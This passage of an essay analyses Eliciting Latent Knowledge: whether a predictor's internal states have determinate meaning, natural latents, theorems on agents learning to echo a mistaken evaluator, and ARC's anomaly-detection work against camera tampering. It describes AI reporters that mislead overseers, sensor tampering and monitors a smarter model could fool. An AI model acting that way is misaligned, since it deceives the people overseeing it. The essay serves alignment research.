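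If the teacher's answers don't determine what an internal state means, the state's causes and effects might. On this view, a pattern of activations means "the diamond is there" if diamonds cause it and it leads to suitable forecasts. Causes outside the network matter because internal structure alone doesn't determine meaning. For example, an unlabeled model of planets circling a sun could be mistaken for the old model of electrons circling a nucleus.

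Putnam expected this reply and objected that the word "cause" also needs an interpretation. He argued that a causal theory of meaning only adds more sentences for the logician to make true. David Lewis answered that the theory requires words to actually stand in the right causal relation to things, not just that the sentence saying they do be true under some interpretation. Lewis's answer seems right, and it suits networks particularly well because researchers can test experimentally what causes a given pattern.

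The harder problem is that a pattern of activations has several causes. The diamond reflects light, the light forms a picture in the camera, and the picture produces the pattern. The diamond, the light and the picture normally occur together, so the pattern could mean any of them. In a hidden theft, the diamond is gone but the picture remains. If the pattern remains too, it may always have meant the picture, or it may mean the diamond, in which case the predictor has made a mistake.

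How the predictor uses the pattern can help decide between these readings. If the predictor correctly forecasts an empty pedestal after a camera reset while the pattern is still active, it is relying on something else to keep track of the diamond, and the pattern probably means the picture. But if two readings fit all of a pattern's causes and uses, a theory of this kind provides no further way to choose between them, and the meaning is indeterminate.

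### Simplicity

Scrambled dictionaries tend to be complicated, so one could choose the simplest dictionary that fits. Code-breakers rely on something similar. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but usually only one of them turns a message of about thirty letters into readable English.

Christiano and colleagues hope for a similar experience with predictors. They imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but with the code they might find the correspondence between its parts and everyday objects in a few years, and it might then "click into place".

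But unlike a code-breaker who knows that the message is in English, researchers don't know in advance that a predictor's states encode human concepts. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more general versions of ours, and people may not recognise them as concepts at all.

Choosing the simplest reporter can also go wrong when the content is perfectly clear, as it does in the Game of Life when the objects are large. Lewis's preference for natural contents avoids this mistake, but applying it requires specifying how natural each content is and how much naturalness can make up for a poorer fit. Sutter and colleagues describe the same difficulty for their maps, since they know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

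### Training history

The name "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and speakers have passed it on ever since, so the way people use the word today doesn't fully explain what it refers to. The history of a network's features might similarly help determine what they mean.

To use that history, researchers would control the order of the training data and interpret the network as it learned. If they knew the next batch would introduce cats, they could look for a new feature, label it and follow it through later training. They would start while the network was simple enough to understand completely, and try to keep up as it became more complex by building each interpretation on the previous one. They could then train a reporter on the work of experts who had learned to do this, though the reporter would also learn any mistakes the experts made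 consistently.

The main objection is that a feature's origin also needs interpreting. A feature that forms when the cat pictures are introduced may respond to cats, to fur, or to whatever people label "cat", which is again the human simulator's reading. Later training can also change what a feature responds to, and if the predictor's concepts change as abruptly as scientific theories sometimes do, researchers may lose track of the old ones.

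It also matters whether training history is evidence of what a state means or part of what makes it mean that. As evidence, it could reduce underdetermination. It could remove indeterminacy only if it partly constitutes meaning. But then an exact copy of the predictor, assembled by accident with no training, would make all the same forecasts while its states lacked the meanings that training gave the original. This is odd, because the owner would still want to know what the copy implied about the diamond.

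### One footballer, two methods

ELK assumes that the predictor knows about the diamond, however alien the predictor may be. "Diamond" must therefore be a useful category for the predictor as well as for people. One might also expect it to be useful to both for roughly the same reasons, since both are dealing with the same diamond in the same world.

Two methods can track the same thing even when almost nothing in one corresponds to anything in the other. Suppose two people want to know where a famous footballer is. One uses a hidden GPS tracker, which works because people move continuously, so where he is now narrows down where he can be in a minute. The other reads about him online and uses his family life and the dates of tournaments to predict where he will be.

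A translator could work for some questions and fail for others. It could match the two estimates of where he is, but it would have much more trouble with why he is there, because the GPS method contains nothing about tournaments. Similarly, the predictor might have a state that tracks the diamond perfectly but none that naturally corresponds to "the thief tampered with the camera".

### Natural latents

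In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a concept is certain to carry over from one model to another. They start from the fact that two models can make the same predictions with very different internal variables. They call this indeterminacy and credit Quine. It differs from indeterminacy of meaning, because each model's variables could have definite meanings, and anyone able to inspect both models would see how the variables differ.

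The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between these parts with a hidden, or latent, variable. There are three conditions:

- *Agreement*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once one knows the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
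- *Redundancy*: one can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is "natural". The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. One can measure it in either of two well-separated regions, and given the temperature, the positions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

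Suppose that agreement holds and that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must contain any information they share. For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be determined by X₁ alone and by X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

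The result survives if the conditions hold only approximately. If ε₁ is the error in mediation and ε₂ the error in redundancy, both in bits, then knowing Bob's latent leaves an uncertainty about Alice's of at most

ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias that someone flips in two batches of 1,000. The two batches will usually have the same majority, so one can infer the first batch's majority from the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

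There is some reason to expect shared concepts in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They add that different neural networks seem to converge on similar representations. But they say that natural latents do not always exist. When one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but does not identify it, and the agents still have to work out which words go with which latents. The theorem therefore does not determine the choice between reporters.

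The theorem is also weakest in the cases that ELK is about. Suppose Alice owns the vault and her latent is whether the diamond is there, Bob is the predictor, and X₁ and X₂ are the footage from two cameras. Redundancy requires each camera's footage to reveal whether the diamond is there, and this condition fails when a theft is hidden from both cameras.

The approximate version doesn't repair this, because its errors are averages. Suppose that one in every 1,000 pictures of a diamond hides a theft, and that the cameras are otherwise reliable. The uncertainty that a picture leaves about the diamond is then at most

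−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

If the predictor's latent satisfies mediation exactly, the theorem allows an uncertainty of twice that, about 0.023 bits. A latent that recorded only what the pictures show would leave at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so it would meet this bound while missing every hidden theft.

The owner could choose other observations, such as the picture after a camera reset and the report of a jeweller who visits the vault. Each would reveal that the diamond was gone, so its absence might be natural over that pair. But the agreement condition would then be harder to satisfy, because the predictor knows that certain plans corrupt the camera and people don't know this. The predictor and people may well expect different results from the reset and the inspection.

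## Does the worst-case problem stay well posed?

A problem is well posed if there is a fact about what would count as solving it. Worst-case ELK asks for a method that works on every predictor training could plausibly produce, and some of those predictors may have internal states with no determinate meaning. But a wrong answer counts against the method only if the predictor unambiguously knew a better one. A predictor whose states have no determinate meaning can't unambiguously know anything, so no method could fail on it, however misleading the reporter's answers.

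### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues deal with ambiguity mainly by limiting which questions the reporter must answer. Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The reporter needn't explain new concepts or decide what a word means in strange circumstances. They think this may be enough for safety, because people mainly need AI systems to protect them while they work out harder questions for themselves. In their view, something has already gone wrong if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

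Whether a failure is clear is a matter of human judgement, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu say that every approach they knew of in 2021 failed in cases that nobody would dispute. As long as that remains true, the vagueness of "knows" does little harm, because people can agree that an approach fails in those cases without agreeing on exactly what counts as knowing.

One of several borderline cases used to test the restriction adapts the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after people have replaced all its planks. Someone asks an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The AI should say "yes", even though it has no variable for a lasting object. If someone has swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened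 to it. That answer would be just as wrong if someone had replaced the chair bit by bit within the minute, although people could then argue about whether it is the same chair.

In another case, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so ELK doesn't require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" But the reporter must not say that the strawberry came from a plant. If the AI made the plant too, one can ask where that plant came from, and so on back to a plant that grew before the AI did anything unusual.

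In another example, the people in charge believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the reporter should ideally say that miasma was present, because the pattern people use the word to explain has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that there was no miasma. But Christiano and colleagues would never accept a mistake about miasma as a counterexample, because the human theory is too poor to make the right answer unambiguous.

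In the last case, a man named Bob has tiny machines in his neurons. Alice asks him for a random number and he says "7". Even if the machines influenced his choice, the reporter may call it random, because people have no better explanation for it. Then Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this answer, which is that he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and supplied the answer, it is clearly wrong to say that he answered from memory.

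In most of these cases, asking why something looks normal gives a clearer answer than asking what it is. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary history from unusual ones, such as a camera pointing at a moving picture of people, or actors pretending to be happy. It needn't describe the unusual history, and could answer "It happened by chance", as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

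Narrow elicitation leaves out some dangers. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advert that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer never notices anything wrong, and the reporter needn't mention the advert. Christiano and colleagues hope to handle such manipulation separately. The viewer could just as well have seen many other adverts, almost none of which would have led to paperclips, so an AI could discount a conclusion that depends on this one. They consider the idea plausible but far from settled.

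The borderline cases all involve vagueness in human words or theories, so limiting the questions to avoid them removes ambiguity only from the human side of the translation. Even if the question "Is the camera showing what is in the room?" is clear, there may be no fact about which answer the predictor's states correspond to.

### When every interpretation agrees

One could make "unambiguously" precise by borrowing from supervaluationists in the philosophy of language, who say that a vague statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words exact. A predictor would then unambiguously know a better answer only if that answer is better on every acceptable interpretation of the predictor.

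Let I be the set of acceptable interpretations, meaning those that no fact about the predictor rules out. Each interpretation i gives a probability Pᵢ(A) that answer A is right. The reporter's answer A then fails if there is some other answer A′ for which

Pᵢ(A′) > Pᵢ(A) for every i in I

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera replay old footage, and that one of the predictor's internal states is active whenever this happens. The state might mean that a thief has set up a replay, that the camera is replaying footage for any reason (perhaps guards do this during tests), or that the camera's memory has a fault. No plan in training interrupted a replay, and nothing else about the predictor favours one of these readings.

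| What the state means | The camera is showing the room | The diamond is on the pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| A thief has set up a replay | 1% | 2% |
| The camera is replaying footage | 1% | 70% |
| The camera's memory has a fault | 10% | 90% |

If the owner asks whether the camera is showing the room, "no" is a better answer than "yes" under every interpretation, so the human simulator's "yes" fails. If the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, "no" is better under the first interpretation and "yes" is better under the other two. Neither answer fails, so the human simulator passes. The owner can accept this, because a "no" about the camera is enough to reject the plan. ELK can therefore tolerate some indeterminacy, provided that at least one question has the same answer under every interpretation and that answer is enough to warn the owner.

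Whether an answer passes also depends on the alternatives offered. Suppose the reporter has to choose between "the diamond is there", "a thief took it" and "someone swapped it for a fake". One interpretation gives these answers probabilities of 8%, 90% and 2%, and another gives them 8%, 2% and 90%. "The diamond is there" passes because neither alternative is more likely than it on both interpretations, even though both interpretations make it 92% likely that the diamond has gone. It would fail if the owner had asked a yes-or-no question, because "no" would be more likely than "yes" on both interpretations.

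### What the test lets through

We can add a fourth acceptable interpretation to the table, on which the state means only that the picture may tear. Worn cables cause most tears, so on this interpretation there is a 60% chance that the camera is showing the room and an 85% chance that the diamond is there. The interpretations now disagree about the camera as well. The human simulator passes the test on both questions, although the thief still has the diamond.

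Adding an interpretation to I can remove failures but never create one. An answer fails only if a single rival beats it on every interpretation in I, and that rival then also beats it on any subset of I. If I is so large that every answer beats every other on some interpretation, no answer fails, and the human simulator counts as a solution.

The problem remains well posed in the sense that, once someone has fixed the set I of acceptable interpretations, each answer either fails or does not. But it gets easier as the predictor gets harder to interpret, which is the opposite of what a safety standard should do. The formal statement of ELK lets the builder change how the predictor is trained, and a change that scrambled its internal states could enlarge I. Fewer answers would then count as failures, even though the reporter was no more helpful.

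### What the impossibility theorems need

The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues depend on a formal definition of honesty, which uses two causal models of the same environment. M* describes how the environment really works, and Mᴬ describes how the agent takes it to work. If someone asks about a variable Y and the agent has observed o, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

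with the probabilities taken from Mᴬ. If the question asked for a probability or an average instead of a best guess, the definition would have to change.

An honest answer can be false. In one example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and calls a player offside in one of the rare cases when the linesmen are wrong. The referee is honest but not truthful. The reverse problem arises when an agent knows the truth but earns its reward by agreeing with someone who doesn't.

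Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. This means that, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict sometimes differs from the most likely truth. For example, the agent might be 97% sure that the diamond has gone, but also 95% sure that the evaluator will say it is there. If it scores a point for matching the evaluator, "yes" earns 0.95 points on average and "no" earns 0.05, so an agent that performs optimally says "yes". Random slips don't have this effect. If the evaluator knew the truth but misreported it one time in ten, the verdict would be "gone" with probability

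0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.876

and the honest answer would still earn more.

Friedl and colleagues also have to show that the agent believes "no" before they can call the optimal "yes" dishonest. They rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem that a sufficiently capable agent's causal model must match the real one, so Theorem 5.1 holds only under the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Agents with these goals give the same answers throughout training, so a method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce either one. Their answers differ when the evaluator is wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the method is to produce the agent that matches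 the evaluator.

The proof of Theorem 5.2 can use an agent whose model of the world is stipulated to be correct, so it is clear what that agent believes. The result would hold even if other agents had indeterminate beliefs. A proof that some method *succeeds* would be harder to defend, because it would need a definition of the honest answer for every agent that training might produce.

Friedl and colleagues' definition relies on their assumption that the agent's model has the same variables as the true model. If Mᴬ has no variable for the diamond, it gives no probability that the diamond is there. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model, and leave the question for future work.

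One could repair the definition with a function g that computes the human's variable from the agent's variables V. The honest answer would then be the value y that maximises Pr(g(V) = y). If only one such function is acceptable, the repaired definition works as well as the original. If several are acceptable, there may be several honest answers, and one again has to decide whether an answer must be wrong under every acceptable function to count as a failure. If no function is acceptable, the definition gives no honest answer.

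### Asking only for beliefs

A more modest problem would be to elicit what the predictor believes, with no guarantee that it is true. This relaxes ELK less than it seems to, because the original standard already allows honest mistakes, but it does change what the reporter learns to do. A reporter trained to be right about the vault can learn to infer the vault's state independently, since its training doesn't specifically require it to use the predictor's beliefs. If it is trained to report those beliefs, it learns to interpret the predictor's network, and experts who understood part of that network could check its interpretations without knowing where the diamond was.

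The modest problem still requires there to be a fact about what the predictor's states mean. A faithful report can also leave out something important. Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade in 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and a plan would turn it into nephrite. The reporter says "yes" when asked whether the jade is still there. That answer is correct in the English of 1763, but it would omit something serious if only jadeite had the properties the owner needed.

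A stricter version would add a warning when an answer depends on distinctions that people don't yet make. The reporter would evaluate each possible answer under many ways of refining human concepts and give the warning if the results varied a lot. It shouldn't answer using the refined concepts, because it would then be using familiar words in senses that people don't know.

The same device could handle rival interpretations of the predictor. With the fourth interpretation included, the probability that the diamond is on the pedestal ranges from 2% to 90%. The reporter would report that the answer is unclear, and a cautious owner would reject the plan. Greater indeterminacy would then produce more warnings instead of fewer failures. But a very alien predictor might trigger a warning for nearly every plan, leaving the owner with only plans that people could have thought of themselves.

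### Flagging unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to do without both knowledge and beliefs. Christiano, who wrote it, proposes to ask whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the normal reason:

1. Collect cases in which the camera shows a diamond and people are confident that the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and its inputs, for why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond in these cases.
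3. When a new plan leads to a forecast of a diamond, check whether the same explanation applies.
4. If it doesn't, flag the plan.

Suppose the usual explanation for why the video picture stays the same is that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails. It fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the arrangement survives because small disturbances can't dislodge the atoms, but here the thief caused a huge disturbance and then restored the arrangement.

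In one respect, "same reason" is more determinate than "same content". People can argue about whether an atom-for-atom replica is the same diamond, but the picture clearly stayed the same for a different reason. The method also compares the predictor with itself, so it doesn't need to translate the predictor's states into human concepts. It doesn't matter whether a state means "diamond" or "undetached diamond part", as long as it plays its usual role.

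It is hard to say what counts as one reason. The Alignment Research Center admits it has no adequate definition of an explanation, and offers a simplified model in which separate reasons each account for some share of the cases. Suppose locked doors account for 60% of the reassuring pictures in training, guards for 39.5%, and replayed footage, which nobody noticed, for 0.5%. People don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for no more than 1% of the pictures. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the pictures is therefore "plausibly good". The method flags a new plan if some plausibly good set fails to explain its picture.

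| Reason for the new picture | Most that a set can cover without this reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locked doors | 40% | No flag |
| Guards | 60.5% | No flag |
| Replayed footage | 99.5% | Flag |

The result depends on how finely we divide the reasons. If we counted 79 equally common kinds of successful guarding, each would cover 0.5% of the pictures. A plausibly good set could leave out any one of them, so the method would flag every success by the guards. The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme example with a billion equally common reasons and a limit of one in a billion. The center suggests making the limit smaller, or asking the AI for plans whose reasons are spread more like those in training. But it isn't clear that any fact about a network determines a single correct way to divide its reasons.

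Indeterminacy has the opposite effect here to its effect in the all-interpretations test. If more sets of reasons count as plausibly good, there are more chances that one fails to explain the new picture. The method will then flag at least as many plans as before, so it errs towards caution. But if someone could assemble a "reason" from hand-picked cases, then for any given picture, some plausibly good set would leave it out. The method would then flag every plan, which would make it useless.

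More seriously, false alarms can also arise when the owner wants the vault to do something new. If nobody tried to rob the vault in training, the first clever defence against a thief will keep the diamond in view for an unusual reason. Vaniver, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum post of the proposal (paulfchristiano, 2022), objected that the important cases are typically ones where people want things done for unusual reasons.

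Christiano's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond affects them both. For a new plan, one looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but explains as little of their agreement as possible. If a new defence has kept the diamond safe, any explanation of the two readings involves the diamond and so also explains why they agree. If a thief has tampered with both sensors, one can explain each reading by a separate piece of tampering and leave their agreement unexplained, and the method flags the plan only in this case.

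This remedy brings back part of the problem of content. It identifies "the diamond is safe" as the point where the causes of the two sensor readings meet, but they might also meet at "a stone with the right look and weight is on the pedestal". If they do, a good fake is a new way of producing the usual common cause, and the method might not flag it. More sensors would narrow the possibilities, but the method would then depend on having the right sensors.

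Researchers at ARC have also considered checking for tampering by removing half of a plan's actions, since half-finished tampering tends to show. Removing half the actions from an honest plan may cause the diamond to disappear, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the plan was to fake the pictures, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. This check can wrongly flag an honest plan if a thief is also attacking the cameras, because removing half of the defence would leave some cameras in the thief's control, and their pictures would conflict with those from the others.

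Tests on real networks have had mixed results. The 2025 paper *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes many kinds of detectors applied to models that researchers had trained to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases well on some tasks, but none worked everywhere.

### Different reasons that look the same inside

Even if two reasons are clearly different, there may be no practical way to tell which one is at work. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes. For example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a,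 as 15 does when a is 2, because 2¹⁵ leaves 8 when divided by 15.

A few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass the Fermat test for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So 7 and 561 pass for different reasons, but someone who knew only the Fermat test could not tell them apart. If they used an AI to find a large prime with some further property that primes rarely have, the AI might well return a Carmichael number.

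Similarly, a predictor might forecast pictures of safe and happy people through a calculation that comes out the same whether the people are safe or someone has tampered with the sensors. Even a perfectly honest report of that calculation couldn't reveal which was the case. This differs from indeterminacy of meaning, because 561 definitely isn't prime and the people definitely are or aren't safe. But the effect on ELK is the same. A false "yes" to whether the people are safe counts as a pass, because the predictor has no better answer to elicit.

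The Alignment Research Center considers excusing such cases but advises against it because, while "knowledge" remains so vague, doing so risks "sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand". The all-interpretations test carries the same risk, since it excuses a false answer whenever the interpretations disagree.

Efficient primality tests that catch Carmichael numbers exist, and Christiano knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. But mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before they found those better tests, and training might likewise produce a calculation without a way to check it. Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out tampering.

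If that fails, one option is to make sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond. Another is to make them robust enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident, then argue that a system that tampers deliberately must be able to recognise what it is doing. A third is to define knowledge precisely and, before relying on the predictor, verify that it knows what is going on. That would close the loophole in the original problem, because a predictor too confused or too alien to know about the theft would fail the check instead of letting the reporter pass.

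### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) at first made anomaly detection central to its work on ELK. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes ARC's three-part plan: define explanations formally, find them for important behaviours, and check whether a particular case of a behaviour is "because of" a given explanation. Finding explanations seemed the part most likely to fail, since there was no simple reason to expect it to be feasible.

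By 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was putting more effort into estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe. One could build a detector that rates each of the model's outputs and average its ratings over all the inputs the model might receive. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes two obstacles. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and trying random inputs is very slow if catastrophes are rare. If a catastrophe happened once in a billion inputs, a million trials would probably find none.

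The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore looks for ways to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. Its main conjecture, stated in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is that for any type of network there is such an estimator that does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights. Trained networks are harder because the estimator has to account for the structure that training gives them.

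This programme needs a definition of the outcome to avoid, although it needs no account of what the predictor knows. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient and describes it as the most neglected part of the agenda. This ingredient is a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world. If the score depends only on what cameras show, the estimate will not include thefts that the cameras fail to record. Specifying what counts as a catastrophe therefore brings back some of the difficulty about content.

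ARC also plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, in case the finished network's weights are scrambled. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing in practice beyond what the program does, and inspecting weights scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case. Many ELK proposals read only the finished predictor, so they would have no record of how its structure formed.

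Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the Alignment Research Center, nobody has turned the idea of a low loss "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Without a definition to test, it is still unclear whether "same reason" is determinate.

Christiano announced in 2026 that he had returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the research rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still expects explanations to help with training models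 on the causes of what people observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
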